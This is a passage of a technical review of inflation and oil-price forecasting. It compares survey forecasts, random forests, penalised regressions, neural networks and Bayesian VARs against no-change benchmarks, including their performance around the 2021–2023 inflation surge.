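The trend can also come from surveys instead of past data. Faust and Wright (2013) compared many methods in *Forecasting Inflation* and found that survey forecasts beat models, often by a wide margin. They also found that a very simple method can be nearly as accurate as the surveys. It starts at the survey respondents' estimate of inflation in the current quarter and moves smoothly to their long-run forecast, using the same formula as the half-life model of exchange rates.

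Suppose inflation is now 4 percent, the long-run survey forecast is 2 percent and the forecaster assumes that the gap shrinks by 20 percent each quarter. The forecast is then 2.8 percent for the fourth quarter ahead and 2.3 percent for the eighth. Forecasts made this way were about as accurate as the surveys themselves and at least as accurate as the models.

The long-run value can move faster than the past average in the half-life model. If respondents learn that a central bank has adopted a lower target, their long-run forecast can drop at once, whereas an average of past inflation takes years of new data to adjust. The estimate for the current quarter helps mainly at short horizons, because respondents have already seen petrol prices and part of the quarter's price data.

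Andrew Ang, Geert Bekaert and Min Wei also found that survey forecasts for 1985 to 2002 nearly always beat an ARMA model, the most accurate of their single-variable models. Stock and Watson call this surprising because little else had beaten such models after 1984. Ang, Bekaert and Wei suggest that professional forecasters notice structural change before it shows up in a regression. That explanation is plausible, since inflation drifted down for much of the period, but it implies that surveys might have less of an advantage when the trend is stable.

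Central-bank staff have a more mixed record. The Dallas Fed summarises work by Christina and David Romer, who found that Federal Reserve staff forecasts of inflation had substantially lower squared errors than private forecasts in earlier periods. The staff's advantage over a naive forecast depends on the period. Sims found that the Greenbook, the staff's briefing for the Fed's policy committee, beat a forecast that inflation would stay at last year's rate from 1979 to 1995, but not from 1984 to 1995. Atkeson and Ohanian found a U of 1.01 for 1984 to 1996, meaning the staff were about as accurate as the naive forecast. Like Phillips curves, the staff seem to have done best when inflation was changing most.

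### Two years ahead

Fewer studies look 24 months ahead. Atkeson and Ohanian stopped at 12 months, as did Ang, Bekaert and Wei. David Stockton and James Glassman reported that a Phillips curve's RMSE was 0.80 times that of an autoregression eight quarters ahead, for 1977 to 1984. This fits the 0.74 and 0.78 in the table above, because the autoregression and last year's rate were equally accurate at that horizon. Fabio Canova tested forecasts four and eight quarters ahead for the G7 countries from 1996 to 2000 and found that, for the United States, models with one or two predictors did not improve on last year's rate.

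The years from 1970 to 1983 contain only seven separate two-year periods, and two big rises and falls in inflation dominate them. The 21 years from 1984 contain about ten such periods. Even the U of 1.46 for the unemployment Phillips curve may partly reflect a few bad episodes, such as the late 1990s, when low unemployment did not bring higher inflation.

A long-run anchor should help more at 24 months than at 12, because last year's rate says less about inflation in the year after next. Suppose year-on-year inflation varies around a known target, with a correlation of 0.6 between rates one year apart and 0.36 between rates two years apart. The formulas for a constant average and for a gradual return, given earlier, then imply:

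| Forecast | U, 12 months | U, 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Always the target | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Gradual return to the target | 0.89 | 0.82 |

Marie Diron and Benoît Mojon studied US inflation excluding food and energy from 1995 to 2007. The previous year's rate was the best forecast four quarters ahead, but a constant 2 percent was better eight quarters ahead. No forecaster could have relied on the 2 percent figure in 1995, because the United States had no official inflation target then and Diron and Mojon chose the figure knowing how the period had turned out. In the euro area, where the central bank did have a stated aim, Coroneo and Iacone's autoregression was much more accurate than a constant 2 percent four quarters ahead but only slightly more accurate eight quarters ahead.

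These samples all come from years when central banks kept inflation close to target. Almost any method whose forecasts return to 2 percent will look good at long horizons in such a period, though it would have been wrong throughout the 1970s.

### The surge of 2021

US consumer prices rose by about 1.4 percent during 2020. In 2021, annualized monthly inflation averaged 6.93 percent. *Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) shows that surveys, official projections and models all failed to predict this increase. In January 2021 the Blue Chip consensus of private forecasters was 2.0 percent for the year, and in February the Congressional Budget Office projected 1.9 percent. In March the Fed's policymakers projected 2.4 percent for the price index of personal consumption, which rose by about 6 percent.

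Stevanović also compares the average of the forecasts each source made during 2021 with the 6.93 percent, and this probably overstates some of the errors. In December, when most of the year's price data were already public, the Blue Chip consensus was 4.6 percent, with hardly any disagreement. The respondents were probably forecasting the rise in the average price level from 2020 to 2021, which was about 4.7 percent.

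The model forecasts are easier to compare because Stevanović used data only through December 2020 to forecast each month of 2021. The last column of the table divides each model's error for the year by the error from assuming inflation would stay at 1.4 percent. Each ratio compares two errors from a single year, so it is weak evidence of a model's general accuracy.

| Forecast made with data to December 2020 | Average for 2021 | Error relative to no change |
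|---|---|---|
| No change from 2020 | 1.4% | 1.00 |
| Autoregression with drifting coefficients | 1.7% | 0.94 |
| Average of five machine-learning models | 3.0% | 0.71 |
| Model that switches between high and low inflation | 3.3% | 0.66 |
| ARMA model, 1960–2020 data | 3.5% | 0.62 |
| ARMA model, 1973–80 data | 6.2% | 0.13 |
| ARMA model, plus its errors from 1978–79 | 6.8% | 0.02 |

Every model beat the no-change forecast, but most still forecast inflation at least 3 points too low. The machine-learning average, which includes a random forest (covered in the next section), used about 128 economic series and did worse than an ARMA model that used only past inflation.

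Stevanović argues that the sample caused the failure much more than the choice of model did. Most of the years since 1960, and all the recent ones, had low and stable inflation. The ARMA model's coefficients imply a long-run average of 0.49 / (1 − 0.86), or 3.5 percent, and its forecasts stayed close to it. When he estimated the same model on 1973 to 1980 only, the long-run average became 0.83 / (1 − 0.90), or 8.3 percent, and the forecast climbed toward it from 4.4 percent in January to 7.5 percent in December. A model that learns from new data could not help, because in December 2020 there were no data from the surge yet. The model with drifting coefficients did worst because the falling prices of 2020 pulled its forecast down.

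His other correction kept the model unchanged and added to its forecasts the errors it would have made from February 1978 to January 1979. The average corrected forecast was within 0.1 points of average actual inflation, but partly because large monthly errors cancelled out. For October, the corrected model predicted 4.7 percent, and actual inflation was 11.5 percent. Its monthly RMSE was 3.3 points, compared with 4.3 for the uncorrected model and 2.4 for the one estimated on 1970s data.

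A forecaster in December 2020 would have needed a reason to pick the 1970s. Stevanović points to public signals at the time, including record strain on supply chains, recovering oil prices and very loose monetary and fiscal policy. He also tried a version that gave more weight to months when oil prices had grown at a similar rate. It forecast 7.8 percent, but its coefficients imply a long-run average of 14 percent, and its forecasts varied widely from month to month when he repeated the exercise with later data.

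The results do not depend on one exact choice of dates, since 34 of 56 alternative windows gave a forecast between 5.5 and 8.5 percent. Applied to the 1979 surge, the same approach came within half a percentage point of the outcome. Stevanović writes that he used the 1970s analogy in May 2021 and produced forecasts far above any others at the time. These forecasts are the best evidence that someone could have used the analogy in real time, though inflation had already begun to rise by then.

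Both tests cover years in which inflation surged, so they can't show how often the method would give a false alarm. Oil prices also recovered quickly after 2009, and a forecaster who switched to 1970s data then would have predicted high inflation that never came. Instead of choosing a model, a forecaster using this method has to recognise what kind of year lies ahead.

Older households seem to have recognised the rise in inflation sooner than most. In February 2021, before the large price rises, Americans over 60 expected inflation of 4.0 percent over the next year, while those under 40 expected 3.0 percent. By the middle of the year the gap was nearly 2 percentage points. Stevanović attributes this to memories of the 1970s, but the older group had also wrongly expected higher inflation in the calm years before 2020.

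### The fall in inflation

Over the whole episode, the no-change forecast was too low at times and too high at others. Montes-Galdón (2026), in *Deep-π*, re-estimated several models every month from December 2020 to November 2023, including a new trend model in which 122 economic indicators move the trend. The new model's forecasts for the next 12 months were more accurate than those of UC-SV and a random walk, and about as accurate as those of a plain autoregression. In early 2021 it forecast inflation of close to 4 percent over the next year, compared with 2.2 percent in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Actual inflation was 7.3 percent. However, the 36 monthly forecast dates cover only three separate years, and one surge accounts for nearly all the errors.

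Grob and colleagues examined the probabilities that models assign to different inflation rates up to 12 months ahead in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. Bayesian vector autoregressions, which use many predictors, gave ranges that were too narrow, most clearly during the euro area's post-pandemic inflation surge. A no-change forecast with a bell-shaped distribution around it gave generally reliable probabilities.

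The professional forecasters who missed the rise in inflation anticipated its fall earlier than Montes-Galdón's model did. Their forecasts were anchored to long-run inflation, which had led to errors in 2021 but improved accuracy during the fall. US inflation peaked at 9.1 percent in June 2022 and was 3.0 percent a year later, so a no-change forecast made at the peak was wrong by about 6 percentage points, while a forecast of 2 percent was wrong by 1.

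## Inflation: random forests and other machine-learning models

A Phillips curve forecasts inflation from one or two predictors. Machine-learning methods start from a hundred or more monthly series, and an algorithm sets the weight of each. Economists widely adopted these methods after *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment* (Medeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2021) found that a random forest predicted US inflation more accurately than last year's rate, an autoregression or a trend model.

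### From 122 monthly series to a 12-month forecast

In the 2019 working-paper version, Medeiros and colleagues used 122 monthly US series from January 1960 to December 2015, covering output, jobs, housing, money, interest rates, prices and the stock market. They converted series with a trend, such as industrial production, to growth rates. They also computed four factors, weighted averages that capture the movements many series share.

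The model used the latest four monthly values of 122 series and 4 factors, plus four lags of inflation, for a total of 508 predictors. Each estimation window for the 1990s had 360 months, which left about 343 observations at a 12-month horizon after allowing for lags. Ordinary regression fails when there are more coefficients than observations, because infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the past perfectly and most of them forecast badly.

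A direct forecast uses a separate model for each horizon. For a one-year forecast, the researcher pairs the predictors in each past month with inflation 12 months later, estimates the relationship and applies it to the latest data. Unlike a vector autoregression, this method does not require forecasts of unemployment or interest rates for the months in between.

A path-average forecast splits the year into months. One model forecasts next month's price change, another the change in the month after that, and so on up to month h. If m(t+i) is the forecast change in the logarithm of the price index P in month t+i, the forecast for the index is:

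P(t+h) = P(t) × exp[m(t+1) + … + m(t+h)]

Comparing this figure with the index 12 months earlier gives the forecast for year-on-year inflation.

At horizons shorter than a year, the path-average forecast has a built-in advantage over a direct forecast. The year-on-year rate six months from now covers six months of price changes that are already public. The path-average forecast uses those changes exactly, while a direct forecast has to estimate their effect. At 12 months, none of the price changes are known yet, so the advantage disappears.

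*Forecasting Inflation With the Hedged Random Forest* (Beck and Wolf, 2025) compares the two methods on US and Swiss data from 1990 to 2023. The table shows each method's errors for year-on-year US consumer price inflation.

| RMSE, percentage points | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Path average | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

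Beck and Wolf preferred the path average overall, but at 12 months the direct forecast was slightly more accurate for four of their six inflation measures. The path average was slightly more accurate for one, and the two methods tied on the other.

### Ridge regression and the lasso

Ridge regression and the lasso are ordinary regressions with a penalty on large coefficients. Both choose the coefficients β that minimise the sum of squared errors plus a penalty:

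Ridge: Σ(actual − forecast)² + λ × Σβ²

Lasso: Σ(actual − forecast)² + λ × Σ|β|

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers often choose it by cross-validation, which means estimating the model with several values of λ on part of the data and keeping the value that works best on the rest. They first put all predictors on the same scale so that the penalty doesn't depend on their units.

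A ridge penalty shrinks coefficients but keeps every predictor, while a lasso penalty can drop weak ones. Suppose two unrelated predictors have ordinary regression coefficients of 0.30 and 0.05. A ridge penalty that halves coefficients gives 0.15 and 0.025, and a lasso penalty that subtracts 0.10 gives 0.20 and zero. The lasso suits a forecast that depends on a few strong predictors, and ridge suits one that depends on many weak ones. An elastic net mixes the two penalties.

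### Trees and forests

A regression tree sorts past months into groups. The algorithm tries every predictor and every cut-off and picks the split that reduces the squared errors most. For example, if inflation averaged 4 percent over all past months, the first split might be whether energy prices rose by more than 5 percent, which separates months followed by 6 percent inflation on average from months followed by 3 percent. The algorithm then splits each group again, perhaps by unemployment. The forecast is the average inflation that followed the past months in the same group as the latest month.

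Because the later splits can differ between groups, a tree can represent relationships that a linear regression misses. For example, low unemployment may raise inflation only when energy prices are also rising. But a tree is unstable, partly because one unusual year in the data can change the first split and everything below it. The final groups are also small. Medeiros and colleagues grew each tree until its groups held about five months of data.

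A random forest averages many such trees, which the algorithm makes different from one another on purpose:

1. It draws a new sample from the estimation data, in blocks of consecutive months.
2. It grows a tree on that sample, and at each split it considers only a random third of the predictors, or about 169 out of 508.
3. It repeats this 500 times and averages the 500 forecasts.

The averaging helps for the same reason that it helps in combined oil forecasts. If each tree's forecast has a random error with variance s², and the errors of any two trees have a correlation of q, the average of B trees has an error variance of:

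s² × [q + (1 − q)/B]

Suppose monthly inflation contains noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points at an annual rate. The average of a group of five months then has a random error of about 2/√5, or 0.9 points. With 500 trees and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the forest's forecast has an error of about 0.5 points. More trees would hardly reduce this error, because the correlation between trees would remain. Restricting each split to a random third of the predictors lowers that correlation.

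Averaging many trees suits short, noisy samples, in which the data can't identify the best tree. But a forest can't extrapolate. Every forecast is an average of past outcomes, so it can't exceed the highest inflation rate in the estimation data. Dutch inflation peaked at 17.1 percent in September 2022 after a long period near 2 percent. No direct forest that used only the preceding 18 years could have forecast that figure.

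Boosting instead grows small trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier trees, and adds a small fraction of each new tree's prediction to the forecast.

### The forest against last year's rate

Medeiros and colleagues forecast US consumer price inflation for the 312 months from January 1990 to December 2015. They forecast each of the next 12 months separately and added up the results to get a path-average forecast of 12-month inflation. The table gives Theil's U, already in RMSE form. In the second column, the target is inflation in the twelfth month alone and the no-change forecast is last month's rate. In the third, the target is inflation over the next 12 months and the no-change forecast is inflation over the past 12. The last column divides each figure in the third by the trend model's 0.91.

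| Model | U, month 12 alone | U, 12-month total | 12-month total, relative to trend model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Random forest | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Average of many small regressions (bagging) | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Ridge | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Trend model | 0.78 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Lasso | 0.73 | 0.98 | 1.08 |
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 0.74 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
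| Factor model | 0.78 | 1.17 | 1.29 |
| Autoregression | 0.75 | 1.22 | 1.34 |

The forest had the lowest error at most horizons, though boosted trees beat it for the 12-month total. In an initial comparison of four methods for that total, the forest was the most accurate in 68 percent of four-year windows, the trend model in 24 percent and last year's rate in 8 percent. The evidence is weaker than it may appear from the number of months, because 1990 to 2015 contains only 26 separate years. In a test of equal accuracy for the 12-month total, the forest's advantage had a p-value of 0.05 against last year's rate and 0.07 against the trend model.

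Medeiros and colleagues also tested why the forest did better than linear models. When they fitted ordinary regressions to the predictors that the trees had picked, which removes the non-linear relationships, U rose from 0.77 to 0.94. When they grew a forest on predictors picked by the lasso, U was 0.80. For the 12-month total, the non-linear relationships therefore mattered more than how the forest selected predictors. The forest drew mainly on the prices of individual groups of goods, interest and exchange rates, employment and housing. The gains were larger when economic uncertainty was high, especially during and after the 2008–09 recession.

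For core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, last year's rate and the trend model were among the best forecasts of the 12-month total. Much of the random forest's gain may therefore come from predicting food and energy prices.

### A constant forecast as a rival

The figures for the twelfth month alone are weak evidence of forecasting skill, because last month's rate is a noisy benchmark. If monthly inflation varied randomly around a fixed average, always forecasting that average would give a U of 0.71. Every model in the table scored between 0.68 and 0.78.

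The 12-month total is a harder test because the noise in individual months partly cancels, while a small constant error adds up. That is probably why the autoregression's U rose from 0.75 for the single month to 1.22 for the total. Its estimation data included the high inflation of the 1970s, which would have pulled its forecasts toward an average that was too high. A forest can avoid this by matching the latest month with past months of low inflation.

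Last year's rate was an unusually weak benchmark from 2001 to 2015, because US inflation had little persistence from one year to the next. Official figures show that prices rose by 4.1 percent in the year to December 2007, 0.1 percent in 2008 and 2.7 percent in 2009. Those two swings account for 60 percent of the no-change forecast's squared error over the 15 years, based on December figures. A constant forecast of 2.5 percent, close to professional forecasters' long-run expectation for most of the period, has a U of about 0.72.

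For the same years, Medeiros and colleagues repeated their test with real-time data. Their results for the 12-month total were:

| Model, real-time data, 2001–2015 | U, 12-month total |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.65 |
| Trend model | 0.87 |
| Ridge | 0.96 |
| Lasso with predictor-specific penalties | 1.11 |
| Autoregression | 1.21 |

The comparison with the constant forecast is rough, since it uses one date a year instead of twelve. But dividing the forest's 0.65 by the constant's 0.72 gives 0.90, so the forest's advantage shrinks from 35 percent to about 10 percent against a forecast that needs no data. Medeiros and colleagues did not test a constant or a survey forecast, although Faust and Wright had found that surveys were more accurate than models. The trend model that Medeiros and colleagues used was also less flexible than Stock and Watson's, because it let the size of the monthly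 noise change over time but not the size of the steps in the trend.

### Replications in other countries and years

In *The benefits of forecasting inflation with machine learning*, Naghi, O'Neill and Zaharieva (2024) reproduced the main US results and added more methods, data for Canada and the United Kingdom, and forecasts up to October 2022. In this wider comparison, other methods were competitive with the random forest and often more accurate. The random forest did poorly during the pandemic and the inflation of 2020 to 2022, when a model with changing volatility and some versions of boosted trees did better.

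Linear models forecast Dutch inflation more accurately than tree-based models. *Forecasting Dutch inflation using machine learning methods* (Berben, Rasiawan and de Winter, 2025) tested about 60 model versions on 129 monthly series, forecasting inflation up to 12 months ahead from 2010 to 2023 with an 18-year rolling window. Its main benchmark was the strongest of several simple rules, a forecast that extends last month's price change and adds a drift. Its error ratios are therefore not Theil's U as the term is used here.

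Ridge regression with path-average forecasts was the most reliable method. It beat the benchmark at every horizon for core and services inflation, often by a wide margin, while the tree models were relatively inaccurate. How the forecast was constructed mattered as much as the method, since ridge was the worst of the machine-learning models when Berben and colleagues used it for direct forecasts. A possible reason is that year-on-year changes in the predictors and inflation are slow-moving, so an 18-year window contains few independent episodes from which to estimate hundreds of coefficients.

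Before the pandemic, several models beat the benchmark for total Dutch inflation, which includes energy and food, but no model did so consistently once the sample included the inflation surge. For core and services inflation, the gains over the benchmark were larger with the surge included. Berben and colleagues suggest that their data had too few series on energy and food prices to capture the surge.

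The models did not consistently beat the Dutch central bank's official forecasts, which look up to 10 months ahead, except for industrial goods other than energy at some horizons. Central-bank staff know about announced tax changes and energy tariffs, which a model using past data leaves out.

Berben and colleagues review studies of other countries, whose results are similarly mixed. In Japan, forests and boosted trees beat an autoregression beyond the shortest horizons. In China, penalised linear regressions did well. In India, a forest was much more accurate than an ARMA-type model, but only if the sample included the pandemic. In Brazil, Boaretto and Medeiros (2023) found that a forest using both total inflation and its components did very well at medium and longer horizons from the start of the pandemic. By contrast, Naghi and colleagues found disappointing results for the forest in the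 same period.

### Reweighting the trees

A standard forest gives every tree the same weight, although some trees are more accurate than others. Beck and Wolf choose the weights from the trees' past errors. If w is the set of weights, μ the trees' average errors and Σ the matrix of variances and covariances of those errors, they minimise:

(w′μ)² + w′Σw

The weights must sum to 1, and their absolute values must sum to at most 2. Recent errors count more than old ones.

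Some weights can be negative. Suppose the standard deviation of the errors is 1 point for tree A and 1.5 points for tree B, and the correlation between their errors is 0.8. Equal weights give a standard deviation of 1.19, which is worse than tree A alone. The best weights are 1.24 for A and −0.24 for B, which give 0.98. Tree B's errors are similar to tree A's but larger, so subtracting part of its forecast cancels some of A's error.

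Beck and Wolf compared the reweighted forest with a standard one, using 111 US series and path-average forecasts for 1990 to 2023. Their figures are ratios of RMSEs in which the denominator is the standard forest, not the no-change forecast:

| Inflation measure | RMSE relative to standard forest, 12 months |
|---|---|
| US consumer prices | 0.964 |
| US consumer prices, core | 0.934 |
| US personal consumption prices | 0.957 |
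| US personal consumption prices, core | 0.963 |
| Swiss consumer prices | 0.966 |
| Swiss consumer prices, core | 0.923 |

These gains are modest but consistent, and they barely changed when Beck and Wolf varied how fast old errors lose weight. Converting them to Theil's U requires the standard forest's U for the same dates. If that was 1.04 or more for US consumer prices, the reweighted forest would still be no better than a no-change forecast.

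### UK price microdata and the scan test

Chen and colleagues studied how to detect gains that appear only in some years, using the individual price quotes that UK statisticians collected each month for the consumer price index from 1996 to 2024.

Shops constantly add and drop products, so a model can't follow a fixed list of prices. Chen and colleagues instead summarised each month's price changes in 11 categories of spending. For each category they recorded the share of prices that stayed the same, the average of the changes that did occur, and the deciles of those changes, which show their spread. They used boosted trees with these figures and their lags to make direct forecasts for every horizon from one to 24 months.

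Two other forecasts served as benchmarks for the boosted trees that used price quotes. One came from a seasonal ARIMA model, which uses only past inflation and includes, as special cases, a forecast equal to last year's rate and a simple trend model. The other came from the same boosted trees, with macroeconomic series in place of price quotes.

Before 2020 the ARIMA model was more accurate than the microdata forecast at every horizon. From 2020 the microdata forecast won at nearly every horizon, and by the most at long ones. An average over the whole sample would mix the two periods, so Chen and colleagues designed a scan test, which works as follows:

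1. For each date and horizon, it takes the difference between the two forecasts' losses.
2. It adds up these differences over every possible stretch of consecutive months, at every horizon, and scales each sum by its variability.
3. It takes the largest of these scaled sums.
4. It uses a bootstrap to estimate how large that maximum would be by chance.

The scan test's null hypothesis is that the microdata forecast is no better than its rival over any stretch at any horizon. Giacomini and Rossi's fluctuation test examines only one horizon and requires choosing a window length in advance. The scan test only partly scales for variability, because full scaling would let a few lucky months dominate the result.

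The test supported adding the microdata and macroeconomic forecasts to the ARIMA model. Chen and colleagues then combined all three forecasts, using weights that change as forecast errors become known. The combination was about as accurate as the ARIMA model before 2020, but afterwards it had a smaller average absolute error at all 24 horizons. The weight on the microdata forecast peaked in 2023, well after inflation had begun to rise. Weights based on past accuracy always adjust late, as they did in the combined oil forecasts.

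Microdata might help mainly after large shocks because of how firms set prices. In models where firms change a price only when it is far enough out of line, small shocks affect inflation in much the same way whatever the spread of prices. A large shock leads many firms to change their prices, and how many do so depends on how far out of line their prices already were. The data only partly fit this explanation. The gains after 2020 came from the centre and extremes of the distribution of price changes and from the time of year, while the share of firms changing prices contributed almost nothing.

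The evidence on long horizons is limited, because 2020 to 2024 contains only two non-overlapping 24-month periods and one surge in inflation. Chen and colleagues also measured accuracy against an ARIMA model rather than a no-change forecast, so their results don't give a Theil's U at 24 months.

### Revised data

Most of these studies use revised data instead of real-time data. The real-time test by Medeiros and colleagues suggests that the random forest's advantage doesn't depend on revisions. Berben and colleagues had no archive of earlier versions of the Dutch data, so they allowed for publication delays but not for revisions. They acknowledge that they may have overstated the models' accuracy.

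*Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) tested the effect of revisions directly by estimating every model twice, on data as first published and on revised data. It compared four machine-learning models with a random walk, an autoregression and two regressions, one of them a Phillips curve, on US data from 2000 to 2026. The study had nine predictors for each month, of which the simplest models used only one or two. It forecast inflation three, six and 12 months ahead.

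Revisions made little difference to accuracy. Only one of 36 significance tests had a p-value below 0.10, at 0.097, whereas chance would be expected to produce three or four if the tests were independent. The random walk was hard to beat at short horizons, and boosted trees were the only method with consistent gains at six and 12 months.

The random forest used different predictors on revised and real-time data. On revised data, its most important predictor was inflation in personal consumption prices (PCE), a broader measure than consumer price inflation and the one the Federal Reserve prefers. On real-time data, PCE inflation ranked sixth of nine, and the forest used mainly current consumer price inflation. The study attributes the importance of PCE inflation on revised data to hindsight.

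Another explanation is an error in the real-time series. The study reports implausibly large revisions to PCE inflation, with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points and a maximum of 11.1 points, which is higher than PCE inflation ever was in those years. Statisticians rescale the index every few years, so such revisions could arise if someone calculated growth rates from index values with different base years. If so, the forest ignored the real-time series because it contained errors, not because genuine early figures are uninformative.

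### Simple models and horizons beyond a year

Simple models also did well in two comparisons from the previous section. Grob and colleagues, who also tested a version of the random forest that forecasts probabilities, found that plain autoregressions and the no-change forecast both gave generally reliable probabilities. A model can give reliable probabilities and still make larger errors than other models. In the other comparison, a plain autoregression matched the size of the errors from Montes-Galdón's trend model with 122 indicators.

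There is very little evidence beyond 12 months. Medeiros and colleagues, Berben and colleagues, and Beck and Wolf all stop at 12 months, as does *Forecasting in the Fog*. Extending their methods to 24 months would leave fewer observations for estimation and half as many separate test periods. The choice of benchmark would also matter more, because a forest could have a low U against last year's rate and still be less accurate than a constant forecast of 2 percent.

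## Neural networks and pretrained models on short monthly series

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds a constant and applies a curved function to the result. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to reduce the errors on past data. A large enough network can approximate almost any relationship between past and future, and unlike a random forest, it can forecast values higher than any in its data.

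A single neural network layer that connects 64 inputs to 64 units has 4,160 weights to estimate, while a monthly series from January 1995 to March 2022 has 327 observations. If each training example pairs 24 months of history with the next 24 months, the series gives 280 examples. These overlap so much that they contain only 12 separate 24-month outcomes.

### A Bayesian model against 14 rivals

Sengupta and colleagues tested several neural networks on oil prices, inflation and exchange rates, forecasting 12 and 24 months ahead. They used monthly data for the G7 countries from January 1995 to March 2024. For each country, they jointly forecast unemployment, the real effective exchange rate (REER), the three-month interest rate, the WTI oil price and year-on-year consumer price inflation.

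Their own model is a vector autoregression (VAR) with shrinkage. Each of the five variables depends on a constant, on past values of all five, and on four indices built from counts of newspaper articles about economic policy uncertainty, geopolitical risk, US stock-market volatility and US monetary policy. Each equation has 10 coefficients with one month of lags and 25 with four.

The shrinkage is Bayesian, which means that the estimate combines the data with a preset belief about each coefficient. For a single coefficient, it works like this:

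estimate = w × preset value + (1 − w) × regression estimate, with w = s² / (s² + τ²)

Here s is the standard error of the regression estimate, and τ is how far the forecaster allows the coefficient to differ from its preset value. In this family of models, which Christopher Sims and Tao Zha developed in 1998, the coefficient on a variable's own latest value is preset to 1 and nearly all others to zero. These presets describe a random walk, so the shrinkage pulls every forecast toward no change.

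Suppose a regression gives the oil price a coefficient of 0.95 on its latest value, with a standard error of 0.02. Half of any gap from the average would then close in about 14 months. If τ is 0.01, w is 0.8 and the estimate becomes 0.99, so closing half the gap would take nearly six years.

Sengupta and colleagues chose the amount of shrinkage separately for each country and horizon by trying many settings on the estimation data. At 12 months, six of the seven countries had the same tight settings and one month of lags. At 24 months, France's settings were by far the loosest.

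The same search casts doubt on the role of the newspaper indices, which the paper presents as its main innovation. One setting controls how far the indices' coefficients may move from zero, with larger values allowing more movement. The search set it to zero in 11 of the 14 combinations of country and horizon. If the software applied that value literally, the indices had no effect on the forecasts in those cases.

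The 14 competing models were three classical ones (a VAR without shrinkage, a VAR whose coefficients switch between two regimes, and exponential smoothing), five versions of boosted trees and six neural networks. The table shows how often each type had the lowest RMSE for oil, the REER and inflation across the seven countries.

| Type of model | First place, 12 months | First place, 24 months |
|---|---|---|
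| Bayesian VAR | 4 of 21 | 9 of 21 |
| Classical models | 8 of 21 | 7 of 21 |
| Boosted trees | 3 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
| Neural networks | 6 of 21 | 3 of 21 |

Of the Bayesian model's nine wins at 24 months, four were for oil, three for the REER and two for inflation. At 12 months the neural networks won more often than the Bayesian model, but there were six of them, so they had more chances to come first.

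### The missing no-change forecast

None of the 14 competing models is a no-change forecast, and the "Theil's U" in the results is U1, which doesn't measure a model's errors against those of a no-change forecast. The published RMSEs can still be compared with the RMSE of a no-change forecast, because official oil prices are public and the test dates are known. Sengupta and colleagues kept the last 24 months out of the estimation, so the longer test runs from April 2022 to March 2024. The 12-month errors are consistent with actual oil prices from April 2023 to March 2024.

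They describe the test as rolling, but each published RMSE averages the errors along one path from one forecast origin. A "24-month" RMSE therefore covers months 1 to 24 together. For a random walk, it would be about 0.72 times the RMSE for month 24 alone, so the figures are not comparable with the 24-month errors in earlier sections.

By EIA's monthly averages, WTI cost $108.50 a barrel in March 2022 and $73.28 in March 2023. Carrying these prices forward gives an RMSE of $27.1 over the longer test and $7.3 over the shorter one. The next table shows the published RMSEs divided by these no-change RMSEs. N-BEATS, the network that did best on oil, is a chain of blocks, each of which models what the previous blocks left unexplained.

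| Country data in the model | Bayesian VAR, 12 months | VAR without shrinkage, 12 months | N-BEATS, 12 months | Bayesian VAR, 24 months | VAR without shrinkage, 24 months | N-BEATS, 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.54 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| United States | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| France | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Germany | 0.73 | 1.50 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
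| Japan | 1.65 | 0.78 | 1.50 | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| United Kingdom | 1.09 | 1.29 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Italy | 0.74 | 1.50 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.37 |

At 12 months the Bayesian model's average U is 1.00. It does worse against the stronger benchmark, the end-of-March 2023 price of about $75.70, which has an RMSE of about $6.0 as a forecast. The model was more accurate than this benchmark with the German and Italian data and less accurate with the other five.

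The U values at 24 months are lower than almost any others in the oil literature. Even when the no-change forecast uses the end-of-month price, which was about $100 in March 2022, the Bayesian model's U is between 0.3 and 0.7. But the forecasts started just after Russia invaded Ukraine, when oil cost twice its post-1995 average of about $54. The price then fell to around $75 within a year and mostly stayed between $70 and $90.

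A forecast that closes half the gap between the price and its average every 12 months would have had an RMSE of $8.1 over the same path, a U of 0.30. With a half-life of three years, U would have been 0.58. The seven Bayesian forecasts, with RMSEs between $6.1 and $14.2, were about as accurate as these simple rules. The half-lives are illustrations chosen after the event, but they show that the model needed only to predict a return toward the average to be this accurate. From March 2021, when oil cost $62 and was about to pass $100, the same prediction would have been less accurate than a no-change forecast.

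The four first places for oil at 24 months also amount to one success, because all seven models forecast the same price over the same period and differ only in the national data used alongside it. The 24-month RMSE was $6.12 with French data and $14.18 with British data, though there is little reason to expect French unemployment to predict the price of Texas oil better than British unemployment does.

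### Inflation and the yen

For US inflation, the result can depend heavily on the forecast origin. The year-on-year rate was 8.5 percent in March 2022 and 5.0 percent in March 2023. Based on the official figures, the no-change forecast has an RMSE of 3.76 percentage points over the 24 months from March 2022 and 1.57 points over the 12 months from March 2023.

| Model, US inflation | U, 12 months | U, 24 months |
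|---|---|---|
| Bayesian VAR | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| VAR without shrinkage | 0.90 | 1.19 |
| Five versions of boosted trees | 0.31 to 0.54 | 1.11 to 1.21 |
| N-HiTS (neural network) | 1.26 | 0.89 |
| N-BEATS (neural network) | 1.00 | 1.11 |

Boosted trees, like forests, forecast from past outcomes, and most inflation outcomes since 1995 were between 1 and 4 percent. In March 2023 inflation was about to settle a little above 3 percent, so such forecasts were very accurate. In March 2022 it was about to stay above 8 percent for six more months, and the same methods lost to no change. Two studies that each used only one of these forecast origins would have reached opposite conclusions about trees.

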